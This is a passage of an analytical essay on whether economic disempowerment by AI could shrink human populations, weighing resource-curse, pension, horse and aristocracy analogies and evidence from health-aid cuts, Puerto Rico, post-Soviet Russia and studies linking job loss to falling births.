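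Norway took a different route, through elections. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, though its long wars explain some of that poverty. Drago and Laine suggest that state budgets starting to resemble those of such countries would be a sign of the curse taking hold. But Norway and Congo are almost the same by that measure, so it is a poor guide to whether people will be looked after.

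Democracy seems more likely to survive resource wealth if it is well established first. Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery but that those with strong democracies did not. Democracy also seems harder to establish after the wealth arrives. By Smith's count, 16 of 32 undemocratic countries in Africa and the Middle East that stayed resource-poor had become democracies by 2008, but none of the eight that found resources had.

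This is mildly encouraging for countries that are democratic before AI takes over their economies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, however, Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would keep protecting people, because people could start losing economic leverage while they were still building the safeguards. Drago and Laine also want technology that keeps people economically useful, but that may not work for long if AI can do everything more cheaply.

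Even severe neglect might not shrink a population. If infant mortality were at the level of Equatorial Guinea in 2010 and nobody else died before having children, women would need to average about 2.3 children instead of 2.1 to replace the population. A country where women average four children would still grow quickly. In a country where fertility is already well below replacement, the same infant mortality would speed up the long-run decline by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

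### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries already support millions of people who will never work again. Governments keep providing for pensioners even though pensioners use more medical care than the young and pay less tax. This shows that institutions do not drop everyone who stops producing.

Drago and Laine's second reason helps explain why states support pensioners, since pensioners vote. They also have children who work and vote, and who would have to support their parents if the state did not. Today's workers expect to grow old and want state support to last until then. These reasons hold even if pensioners produce nothing, but only while somebody with influence identifies with them.

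The incentive argument has more trouble explaining why societies support disabled people who have never been able to work. They have not paid into the system, and they are seldom numerous enough to decide an election. Self-interest can explain some of the support, since anyone might have an accident or a disabled child, but the rest probably comes from law and conscience. This support is good evidence that societies will pay for people they don't need.

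How far this carries over depends on who pays. Workers now share their income with people they know or might become. In an automated economy, the money would have to come from the owners of AI systems, who may never expect to be poor, or from officials who control the tax on those systems. A majority that could still vote itself an income could live comfortably without working, much as pensioners do today. If its votes no longer controlled the revenue, it would depend entirely on the goodwill of those owners and officials.

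### Horses

People who expect machines to make human workers redundant often point to the horse. US agricultural censuses counted about 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920 and about 3 million in 1959, a halving roughly every thirteen years. By 1959, tractors and trucks had taken over most of their work.

Reduced breeding alone could account for this decline. If a horse lives for 20 years, maintaining a population of 25 million takes 1.25 million foals a year, and maintaining 3 million takes 150,000. If breeders had cut the number of foals to the lower figure by 1939 and held it there, the population would have fallen to its 1959 total without anyone killing a healthy animal. Owners did sell many unwanted horses for slaughter, some of them for pet food, but the census totals don't show how much of the decline came from slaughter and how much from reduced breeding.

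Farmers decided how many foals to breed, and they stopped when foals were no longer profitable. The comparison with people fails here because people decide for themselves whether to have children, and poor people whom the economy hardly uses often have many. An employer who no longer needs workers can reduce births only indirectly, for instance if young people without wages feel unable to start a family.

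Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace them and vote to tax those machines. These protections are weaker for some people than for others, because many own almost nothing and many live under governments they cannot vote out.

Americans still keep several million horses, mostly for riding and sport. A population that is no longer useful can survive if somebody enjoys having it around, but its size then depends on that person's tastes and budget. This dependence is the more worrying part of the comparison, because humans who had lost both property and votes could be in the same position.

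### Aristocrats, owners and faithful AI

The decline of aristocracies suggests a gentler outcome. Industrialists became richer than landowners and elected politicians took over government, but most noble families lost power only relative to these groups and went on living well.

The same history can also be a warning. Aristocrats began with land, education and control of the law, far more than an ordinary employee would have entering the transition, and still could not keep their position once other people were producing the wealth. Where they lost power in a revolution, as in France and Russia, many also lost their property and some were killed.

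Both readings seem right, but about different people. Someone who owns a lot of capital in a country whose courts still protect it resembles the comfortable aristocrat, who does not work and pays his doctor from rent or dividends. The comparison fails for people who live on wages. Servants dismissed from a great house survived because factories and shops would hire them, but in the AI scenario nobody would hire the workers who lost their jobs.

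The people who took over the aristocrats' influence, such as factory owners, were also human. They wanted clean water and competent surgeons for their own families, so society continued to provide what aristocrats needed to stay alive. Machines that gained influence would not need clean water or surgeons.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that people would gradually lose control if each AI reliably served its user. Faithful assistants would make people more likely to notice a slow loss of control. An assistant could tell a patient that a dull-looking budget change will close her clinic, explain how to object and put her in touch with others affected. Assistants could also help officials who did not want to lose control, and those officials could order their own systems to stop.

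This is a strong reply to stories in which nobody understands what is going wrong until it is too late, but a weaker one to Drago and Laine, who assume that people will probably remain in charge of the powerful organisations, at least for a while. In their scenario, the AI systems do what their owners want, and the owners don't need anyone else. The patient's assistant may serve her perfectly, but if she has no money and her vote doesn't count, it can tell her that the clinic is closing and do nothing to keep it open. It would also have to argue against better-funded systems working for the other side.

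### Organised resistance

People facing such a loss would probably resist it. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He expects the spread of AI to create two opposing political camps. One would consist of AI companies and everyone whose living depends on them, including their employees and suppliers. The other would draw on people who had lost jobs, status or control over their lives.

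He gives some reasons why this opposition could be stronger than earlier revolts against machines. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than nineteenth-century weavers. People also respond to what they believe is happening, so if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, those layoffs will still produce opponents of AI.

But having two camps could also make selective neglect easier. A government might keep providing good hospitals for the people whose support it needed and let services decay for everyone else, much as Equatorial Guinea's oil money stays within the president's circle. Fewer people would suffer if the loyal camp were larger. Jedlička does not say how large he expects it to be, and automation would presumably shrink it, since AI companies could replace their own employees too.

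Eibl and Hertog's work suggests that resistance might succeed when it has a permanent organisation, which lets a movement recruit, learn from failure and choose its targets. They expect riots and short bursts of protest to draw little lasting response from rulers. Trade unions and political parties have a permanent organisation, which machine-breakers mostly lacked. However, the evidence concerns movements that threatened to replace the government, and a union bargaining over AI in film scripts does not pose that threat.

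Jedlička's best point may be about timing. He uses the term "social singularity" for a moment when people react so strongly to the AI they expect that they change how others develop or use it, perhaps before the most capable systems exist. If this happens early enough, workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. Institutions would still need them, so the objection that nobody fears a strike by unneeded workers would not yet apply.

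Jedlička accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. By then it could be too late for strikes to matter. Even if people won early, they would be relying on laws and services they had gained while they were still needed. Oman's clinics outlasted the rebellion that prompted them, but the sultan who kept them open still governed through human soldiers and officials.

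## What happens when healthcare and infrastructure are withdrawn

A government or donor can stop paying for health care in a day, but most of the resulting deaths come later. Once funding falls, staff leave and nobody replaces worn-out equipment. Vaccination and medicine deliveries become unreliable, and people die of illnesses that a working clinic would have treated. The delay ranges from weeks to years, and the age of those who die depends on which service they lost.

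### From a smaller budget to a death

HIV programmes have recently gone through the early stages of such a withdrawal. International funding fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026). The cuts affected prevention most. Coverage of drugs that prevent infection fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, and condom funding in one large donor programme fell by 93%.

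AIDS deaths still fell, from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*. Governments had acted quickly to protect treatment for people already receiving it. But clinics are now testing fewer people and starting fewer on treatment, and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, warns that the worst may still be ahead. An untreated HIV infection usually takes years to kill, so the deaths from a cut in 2025 might not appear in the statistics until the 2030s.

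Malaria and cholera kill much sooner. Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact* reports that malaria deaths rose sharply in northern Cameroon after supplies of antimalarial drugs failed. In Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, US-funded water programmes stopped suddenly and families went back to drinking from Lake Kivu. Reported cholera deaths rose from 409 in one year to 1,888 the next. But rebels had captured Goma in January 2025, so the loss of the water programmes probably explains only part of the rise.

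Vaccination programmes can weaken for several years before an outbreak reveals the problem. The Straits Times' *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system* (2026) reports that 90% of the world's infants received a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025, slightly more than the year before, but that a growing number of children start the course and don't finish it, and that measles coverage has stalled. If coverage of a vaccine drops from 90% to 80%, the number of unprotected children born each year doubles. They remain unprotected as they grow up, so each year more children could catch the disease.

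Cuts also leave fewer people to notice the deaths, and clinics that close stop keeping records. Refugees International (2026) counts more than 2,000 clinics that have closed because humanitarian aid fell.

A partial cut can do more damage than its size suggests, because the parts of a health service depend on one another. A hospital that loses electricity also loses its refrigerated vaccines, oxygen machines and perhaps running water. Davide Rasella, an epidemiologist at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health, says in HealthDay's *Slashed Foreign Aid May Cost 9.4 Million Lives by 2030, Study Says* (2026) that "even if you take out a part, you collapse the system".

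### Who dies

Since deaths in old age barely affect later generations, the long-run damage depends on which services are lost.

| Service lost | Common causes of death | Who mostly dies | Effect on later births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, emergency surgery in childbirth, newborn care | Bleeding, infection, premature birth | Newborns and women of childbearing age | Large |
| Vaccines, antibiotics, malaria drugs | Measles, pneumonia, malaria | Children under five | Large, about 20 to 30 years later |
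| Clean water and sanitation | Diarrhoea, typhoid, cholera | Young children, though cholera kills at all ages | Large, mostly delayed |
| HIV and tuberculosis treatment | AIDS, tuberculosis | Adults of working age | Moderate to large, with little delay |
| Heart, stroke and cancer care, dialysis | Heart attack, stroke, cancer, kidney failure | Mostly people over 60 | Small |

About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, 2.3 million of them in their first 28 days, according to El País' *27 millones de niños morirán de aquí a 2030 por causas prevenibles* (2026). Antibiotics for pneumonia, malaria treatments and HIV drugs are among the cheapest products in medicine. Paul Ngwakum, a health adviser at the UN children's agency Unicef, told the newspaper that funding cuts had left less money to buy them.

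Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low*, report that the share of newborns who died before the age of five fell from more than two in five in 1800 to nearly one in four in 1950 and one in 27 in 2024. Medicine was only one reason for the decline, and the history of American waterworks suggests that it is hard to tell how much any single service contributed.

### Clean water in American cities

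Large American cities began treating their water at different dates in the early twentieth century, so researchers can estimate the value of clean water by comparing death rates before and after treatment began. They use cities that had not yet started treatment as a guide to what would have happened without it. The most direct test would be to withdraw clean water from some cities and not others, but nobody would run that experiment.

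The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller made this comparison and attributed nearly half of the fall in mortality in major cities, and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality, to clean water.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) reached a much smaller figure in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*. In an earlier brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anderson and colleagues reported that 79 of Cutler and Miller's 410 infant mortality counts contained transcription errors. Correcting the errors cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths by two-thirds. They then extended the comparison to 25 cities between 1900 and 1940, and added sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk. Filtration lowered infant mortality by 11–12%, but they found no sign that chlorination or any of the other measures had contributed.

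If 150 of every 1,000 infants would otherwise die, a reduction of that size saves about 17 of them. Losing this benefit would be a disaster for their families, but it would undo only a small part of the fall in infant mortality since 1900. Anderson and colleagues suspect that better living conditions and nutrition explain most of the rest, though they call this an educated guess. If they are right, losing the income that pays for food and housing could endanger children more than closing a filtration plant would.

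American cities grew throughout the period, so this case doesn't show depopulation. It also involves adding a service, and removing one might have a different effect. Residents of a modern city of ten million have few wells or clean streams to fall back on, so losing the service could be deadlier than we would expect from the old figures. But parents can now treat diarrhoea at home with sugar, salt and clean water, and most know that boiling water makes it safer.

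### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked much of the island's infrastructure. The first official death toll was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* explains that Puerto Rico had not yet introduced the US procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. If a patient died at home because a blackout had stopped his breathing machine, the certificate might mention only his lung disease.

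Researchers therefore estimated excess deaths. A study for the Puerto Rican government estimated 2,975. A later review of the estimates concluded that, after accounting for people who had left, there may have been between 3,000 and 3,500 excess deaths by early spring 2018.

Emigration lowers the expected number of deaths, so ignoring it understates the excess. Suppose an island of one million people normally has 10,000 deaths a year, and 10,500 people die in the year after a storm. The excess appears to be 500. But if 5% of the residents left just after the storm, the expected number of deaths among those who stayed was 9,500, and the true excess is 1,000.

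The result also depends on the length of the period and the type of data. A Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, more than 70 times the first official count. The margin of error ran from about 800 to 8,500. The survey recorded only a few dozen deaths, so a handful more or fewer would have changed the estimate by hundreds.

The same survey gives the best indication of how much lost services contributed to the deaths. Households went without electricity for an average of 84 days in the last months of 2017, and relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. That share is only approximate because the sample was so small. The government's study found that the increased risk of death lasted longest in the poorest municipalities and among men aged 65 or over, whose deaths probably had little effect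 on future births.

The US Census Bureau estimated at the time that Puerto Rico lost about 130,000 residents, or 4% of its population, in the year to July 2018, nearly all through emigration. Three thousand deaths amount to about 0.1% of the population. Deaths already slightly exceeded births before the storm, so the population would have declined slowly even without it.

### The 2025 cuts to foreign aid

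The authorities wanted to restore the services that the hurricane destroyed, but in 2025 the US government chose to end services that millions of people depended on. In January, President Trump suspended most foreign aid, and in March his administration announced that it would cancel 83% of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Britain, Germany and other donors also made cuts. Newsmax's *UN* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Gates Foundation estimate that worldwide development aid for health fell by just under 27% in 2025.

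Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025) published the best-known forecast of the consequences, *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They first estimated what the aid had achieved. They sorted 133 low- and middle-income countries into four bands by annual USAID spending per person, from less than $1.97 to $7.10 or more. They tested whether countries had lower death rates in years when they were in a higher band, after adjusting for income, sanitation, health workers and other conditions.

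The highest band of USAID funding was associated with 15% lower mortality overall than the lowest band, and 32% lower mortality among children under five. Deaths from HIV were 65% lower and deaths from malaria 51% lower. As a check, Cavalcanti and colleagues ran the same test on deaths from injuries, which most aid should not affect, and found no significant association. They calculated that USAID had prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021.

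The forecast compared a future in which funding stayed at its 2023 level with one in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and then ended. The second had about 14 million more deaths by 2030 (uncertainty interval 8.5 to 19.7 million), including about 4.5 million among children under five.

Critics have mainly attacked the estimate of past benefits. In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, a professor named Brown objects that the study credits USAID with the entire fall in world mortality between 2001 and 2021, plus another 13 million lives. That is possible if mortality would have risen without USAID, but this is hard to believe because average income in the 133 countries more than doubled over the same period and many more people gained access to sanitation.

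The blog post *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* tests a simplified version of the study's analysis, without the adjustments for factors such as income and health care. High spending still went with lower mortality when the blogger formed the spending bands as Cavalcanti and colleagues appear to have done. But the association was no longer statistically significant when he set the bands separately for each year or used a different standard model. A commenter replied that a cruder test should be expected to give mixed results. The exchange does not refute the study's main finding, but it makes its precision look doubtful. Donors may also send money because a country is in crisis, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, and the poorest countries often record deaths badly.

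The forecast also assumes that removing aid undoes whatever its arrival achieved, and it leaves out any response by other governments. Cavalcanti and colleagues describe the scenario as a worst case.

The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, used a simpler method, multiplying the dollars cut by the number of lives that a dollar of aid had saved. It estimated that saving a life cost $3,457 through health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian aid. By its estimate, the fall in US spending in 2025 could cause between 500,000 and a million deaths. The fall in new commitments, which affects later spending, could cause between 670,000 and 1.6 million deaths a year. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected almost 1.8 million deaths for 2025 and about 2.45 million for each year after that.

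Evidence from 2026 suggests that the worst case has not happened so far. According to the Center for Global Development's *Congress*, an appeal for money to restore health data systems, the 2026 aid budget contains enough to help prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths. Some recipient governments also added health funding of their own. Nigeria's lawmakers approved an extra $200 million for health, though US health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million.

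AIDS deaths allow a rough check on the projection by Cavalcanti and colleagues. HIV accounted for about 28% of the deaths they credited USAID with preventing. If it made up the same share of the extra deaths they projected for 2025, nearly 500,000 more people would have died of AIDS that year. UNAIDS estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, so a rise of that size almost certainly did not occur. US funding for HIV had dropped by 26%, far less than in their scenario, and governments kept existing patients on treatment. However, UNAIDS says its estimates do not yet include the full effects of the cuts.

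The 2025 projection implies about 690,000 extra child deaths, a rise of 14% on the 2024 total. Danzhen You, Unicef's head of demography, told El País that past interruptions of aid raised child mortality by 3–4% a year, which would mean fewer than 200,000 extra deaths. The UN's latest consolidated figures stop at 2024, before the cuts, so they can't show which estimate is closer.

Associated Press journalists have documented deaths caused by the closure of USAID, including those of pregnant women and babies in Nepal and of children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia. ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an AP report, says the US government has repeatedly insisted that nobody has died because of the closure. The documented cases establish that the cuts killed people, but not how many. Higher figures, such as the 787,000 deaths quoted in Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths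 by decade's end*, come from models.

A second *Lancet* study, covering cuts by all donors, projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if recent trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts deepen (Kent, 2026, *One year on from dismantling of USAID*). Rasella, who coordinated it, also co-authored Cavalcanti's study, so it is not independent confirmation. A US State Department official dismissed such studies as "rooted in outdated thinking" and said the old system had created dependency.

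Even the deaths predicted in the worst-case forecast would not shrink the population of the countries concerned, which was 6.6 billion in 2021 and had grown by about 1.35% a year since 2001. An extra 2.45 million deaths a year would lower that rate by about 0.04 percentage points. The cuts might also raise births, because they could remove up to 94% of USAID's support for family planning and reproductive health. The long-run effect could still be larger than the immediate one, because Cavalcanti and colleagues found that aid reduced mortality most among women of childbearing age and young children.

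### Russia after 1991

Of the four cases, only Russia combined a large rise in deaths with a lasting fall in population. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* cites an estimate of 4 million extra premature deaths there between 1990 and 1995. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* reports that life expectancy fell to 57.4 years for men and 71.7 for women in 1994, the lowest levels ever recorded in the country. The premature death rate among men rose by 68% in four years, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

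Most of the dead were men of working age, and many of the deaths involved alcohol. The Soviet government had restricted drinking between 1985 and 1988, and male life expectancy had quickly recovered to its mid-1960s level. It fell again after the campaign ended and alcohol became easier to buy. The restrictions may only have delayed some men's deaths by a few years, so a comparison with 1990 probably exaggerates the damage done by the Soviet collapse.

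David Stuckler and colleagues compared post-communist countries and found higher mortality among working-age men where governments had privatised state firms very quickly and on a large scale. They suggested unemployment as the main link. Soviet firms had employed more people than they needed, and even a nominal job gave a man some security and a sense of control over his life. This matters for disempowerment by AI because, if unemployment was the link, losing a place in the economy can kill people who still have access to a doctor.

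The evidence that rapid privatisation raised mortality is mixed. The Czech government privatised quickly by giving citizens vouchers for shares, yet mortality fell fairly steadily there and in Poland during the 1990s, as *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* reports. Alcohol may also be part of how privatisation raised mortality, if men drank more because they had lost their jobs. *Mortality in Transition*, the plan for a large study of the post-communist mortality crisis, points out that earlier researchers had used either data on individuals or routine national statistics, neither of which was enough to trace the whole path from a policy to a death.

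Health care seems to have played a smaller part. *Preventable mortality in the Russian Federation* attributes avoidable deaths partly to failings in the health system, but calls alcohol the main cause of the rise. The ages of the dead support this. Economic turmoil often kills infants and old people, but *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* did not find that pattern in Russia. If vaccination and maternity care had collapsed, infants would have been among the first to die. Russia is therefore better evidence about the effects of losing livelihoods than of losing health care.

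Russia's official statistics separate the causes of its population decline fairly well. Between 1990 and 1994, yearly deaths rose from 1.66 million to 2.30 million, while births fell from 1.99 million to 1.41 million. This turned natural growth of about 330,000 a year into a loss of about 890,000, and the fall in births accounted for nearly half of the change. Immigration from other former Soviet republics offset most of the loss at first. The population peaked at about 148.6 million in early 1993 and fell by about 4% over the next sixteen years.

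The fall in births in Russia in the 1990s also affected later generations more than the rise in deaths did. Most girls still survived to adulthood, but the average number of children per woman fell from almost 1.9 in 1990 to about 1.2 in 1999. Life expectancy started rising again after 1994, but the low number of births in the 1990s left Russia with fewer potential parents in the 2020s.

### From a local withdrawal to a global one

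In Puerto Rico, Russia and the countries that lost aid, people could still get supplies and care from elsewhere. Nigeria could pay for medicines from foreign factories, and Puerto Ricans with kidney failure could fly to Florida. If every wealthy institution stopped providing at about the same time, nobody would fill the gaps. The factories might close too, and then even a government with money could not buy what it needed. Local death tolls therefore probably understate how deadly the same cuts would be worldwide.

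A local fall in population can overstate the loss of life. Most of the people missing from Puerto Rico's total, for example, had moved to the mainland. A worldwide withdrawal of healthcare and infrastructure would have to kill far more people, or prevent far more births, to produce the same percentage decline.

The comparison is also uncertain because the hurricane and the aid cuts gave people little time to prepare, while a withdrawal that followed the spread of AI might take decades. Communities could use that time to train their own nurses or build smaller water systems. But the losses in these cases were all temporary or partial. Puerto Rico got its electricity back, and Russia never closed its health service, so none of the cases shows what happens when a service disappears for two generations.

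If a global withdrawal returned child mortality to its 1950 level, with a quarter of girls dying before the age of five, and women kept having 2.25 children on average, the world's population would eventually halve about every 107 years. That would require losing most of the progress since 1950, far more than was lost in any of the four cases. Parents might also respond by having more children, as families did when many children died young.

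### Whether AI could make care too cheap to withdraw

AI could weaken the whole argument by making medicine so cheap that indifferent governments would gain little by cutting it. Skilled labour is one of the scarcest parts of health care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.9. It also reports that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions by the staff who saw them might have saved many of these patients without new clinics.

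*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how Penda Health, a company with 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI help for clinicians into its medical records software. When a clinician presses a button, the software sends parts of the patient's record to a language model, which returns possible diagnoses, suggests tests and treatments, and points out gaps in the examination. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, reported that clinicians with access to a later version of the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

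This is encouraging, but fewer errors do not necessarily mean fewer deaths, and the two organisations had an interest in a good result. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) notes that evidence on safety in poor countries' clinics remains scarce. The clinics also had staff, medicines and electricity, so we can infer little from the results about what a model could do for patients who had lost all three.

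Drugs can also become very cheap. Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. In UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the agency's director, Winnie Byanyima, expects generic versions to cost $40 per person per year in eligible countries from 2027. At that price, supplying 20 million people with the drug would take $800 million a year, less than 5% of the money available for HIV in low- and middle-income countries in 2025. But by October 2026, only 175,000 people in nine African countries had received it. Someone still has to make the drug, ship it, test people for HIV and give each injection.

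Several parts of health care depend on materials and energy, which better software cannot replace:

- **Hospitals** need sterile operating rooms, blood, oxygen and power at all hours. AI could shorten stays and prevent some operations, but a woman who is bleeding after childbirth still needs a surgeon, or a surgical robot, within reach.
- **Cold chains** are the refrigerators, vans and power supplies that keep most childhood vaccines between 2°C and 8°C from the factory to the clinic. One long failure along the way can ruin a whole batch.
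- **Water systems** need pipes, pumps, tanks and treatment works, with repairs for as long as people use them. The energy for pumping is modest. Lifting a year's water for one person, at 100 litres a day, by 50 metres takes about 5 kilowatt-hours before losses in the pump. Most of the burden lies in building and maintaining the network.

Robots could lower the cost of building and repairing all of these. But if the growth of AI-run industry drove up the price of energy and metals, hospitals and waterworks could become more expensive even as diagnosis became almost free.

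A low price would not guarantee that anyone paid it, either. Foreign aid was about 1% of the US federal budget, and health aid saved lives for a few thousand dollars each, yet the US government cut it. The administration's stated reasons were waste, dependency and national interest, and a cheaper programme would not have addressed the last two. Low cost helps more by letting more people provide care. A charity, town or family could take over a service that costs $40 a year, as South Africa's government promised to do for HIV treatment, but not one that costs $40,000. They would still depend on whoever owned the AI model and the drug factories.

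Cheap medicine would also protect children and younger adults more than older people. An AI adviser with a supply of basic tablets could treat much childhood pneumonia, malaria and diarrhoea, along with HIV and tuberculosis in adults. People who needed dialysis or heart surgery would lose more, and most of them are past childbearing age. The main exceptions are newborns and women in labour, who often need a hospital in an emergency. Nearly half of all deaths before the age of five happen in the first month.

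## How losing work and human company could lower births

A society that no longer needed its people's work could give them all good medical care and still shrink if they had too few children. World fertility is already close to the replacement level, and AI could push it lower by taking people's jobs or by replacing other people in their lives.

### Why people might have fewer children

Wages pay for children, and a steady job lets a couple expect to afford them ten years from now. If AI took away people's wages and no other income replaced them, many would put off starting a family. Births also fall in recessions, but some of the postponed children are born once the economy recovers. If the loss of work were permanent, no such recovery would come, and many of the postponed children might never be born.

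Work also affects who finds a partner. The economist Gary Becker argued that a woman gains more from marriage when her husband earns much more than she does, because he can specialise in paid work while she specialises in raising children. The sociologist William Julius Wilson thought that marriage had declined among poorer Americans because the men had lost decent jobs, regardless of what the women earned. If AI left neither partner able to earn anything, both theories would predict fewer marriages.

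Couples might also decide not to have children if those children seemed to have no economic future. Phones, games and AI companions could take up the time and affection that people would otherwise give each other.

| Cause | Who would have fewer children | What a secure public income would change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income and security | People who lose their wages, soon after losing them | It would remove most of the effect |
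| Fewer couples | Men without work, and the women who would have married them | It would help only if women care about a man's money more than his job |
| No economic future for children | Couples who expect to spend a lot on each child | Little, unless the children could count on the income too |
| Digital substitutes | Young single people, with or without jobs | Nothing, and extra free time could make the effect stronger |

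### Robots and American families

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, studied how industrial robots affected families in the United States between 2005 and 2016 by comparing 741 commuting zones (areas where people live and work). A zone was more exposed to robots if many of its workers had historically been in industries that later installed a lot of them. American firms may install robots for local reasons that also affect families, so they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology.

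Robots hurt men's jobs and earnings more than women's. In zones where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, the income gap between men and women narrowed by 4.2%. Divorces were 9% higher and cohabitation 10% higher. The marriage rate was 1% lower, which could be chance. Fertility fell by 12% within marriage and rose by 15% outside it, but overall fertility did not change. The two changes nearly cancel out because about 40% of American babies have unmarried mothers. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2024, Anelli and colleagues also report no change in overall fertility.

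This result is evidence against the simple claim that births fall when machines take men's jobs. But robots did not put most people out of work, and other researchers have found that robots increased employment in services. A couple could often rely on the woman's wage, which would not be possible if AI could do her job too.

Other changes in men's earnings have also affected births. In the studies that Anelli and colleagues review, a coal boom in Appalachia in the 1970s raised marriage rates and births within marriage, while the more recent fracking boom raised births without changing marriage. When competition from imports cut men's earnings, both marriage and fertility fell. The economist Jessamyn Schaller found that births rise when men's job prospects improve and fall by a smaller amount when women's improve. Her estimates imply that births would fall overall if AI damaged both equally.

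Regional studies of robots could overstate how much general unemployment would discourage marriage, because a man's chance of marrying depends partly on how his income compares with that of other men nearby. Anelli and colleagues cite a finding by Watson and McLanahan that low-income men are less likely to marry if they live in a rich city. Relative income explains about half of the marriage gap between high- and low-income men. A man who loses his factory job while his neighbours keep theirs becomes a less attractive partner than they are, but he would no longer stand out if nearly all of them lost their jobs too.

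### Robots and job loss in Europe

The number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in the European Union tripled between the mid-1990s and 2019, to 114. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) compared regions within Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Robots tended to lower fertility in regions that were heavily industrial, less educated or less technologically advanced. They may have raised it in prosperous, well-educated regions. This fits the idea that births depend on whether people expect to gain or lose from new technology. If AI disempowered humans, most people would lose, so the less educated regions would be the better guide to how births would change.

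Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2016) separated the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing income by following Finnish couples after one partner lost a job because a workplace closed or shrank. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, about three fewer children were born. When men lost their jobs, the number of children did not change, although the family lost more income. The effect on women was concentrated among the highly educated, who may have postponed children while they rebuilt their careers. That reason for waiting would not exist in an economy without careers.

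Finland also has generous unemployment benefits and public childcare, so the finding is encouraging for a population that loses its work but keeps its income. It is weak evidence about people who lose both.

Nobody appears to have published a convincing estimate of how exposure to AI at work affects births. Such an estimate would be difficult to produce so soon, because language models became widely used only in late 2022, couples take time to change their plans, and pregnancy adds nine months. AI also affects office jobs, many of which women hold, so the American evidence on robots and male factory workers may not apply to AI.

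### Fewer couples or smaller families

Births can fall because more people have no children or because parents have fewer. Suppose 15% of women have no children and the rest average 2.3, which gives about 1.96 children per woman. If childlessness doubled to 30%, the average would drop to 1.61. If childlessness stayed at 15%, mothers would have to average about 1.9 children to produce the same drop.

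Whether people are having no children or just fewer helps to identify the cause of falling births. People who can't find a partner, or who prefer a digital one, mostly have no children, whereas couples short of money may stop at one. But some childless people are in couples, and the share who are varies by country.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, calculated that the share of Americans aged 25 to 44 who were married fell from 64% to 54% between 2003 and 2024, and the average number of children in married people's homes fell from 1.66 to 1.55. They attribute 70% of the decline in children per adult to the smaller share of married people and 30% to married people having fewer children.

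The 70% probably overstates how much of the decline comes from people being alone. Marriage fell by ten percentage points, but the share of people without any partner rose by only six, from 29% to 35%, so roughly four points of the fall must reflect couples living together unmarried. In Finland, by contrast, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite research that attributes about three quarters of the decline in first births since 2010 to people who already had a partner. Difficulty finding a partner therefore could not by itself explain most of that decline.

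Some of the recent decline is only postponement. In a separate paper, *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) calculated that American women born in 1975 had an average of 2.16 children by the end of their childbearing years. Women born in 1990 had averaged 1.62 by age 33 and, at 2023 birth rates, would have about 0.38 more, for a total of 2.0. That would be about 7% fewer than the women born in 1975 had, a much smaller drop than the 24% fall in the total fertility rate between 2007 and 2023. Women born after 1990 may have fewer children still.

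### What smartphones did to births

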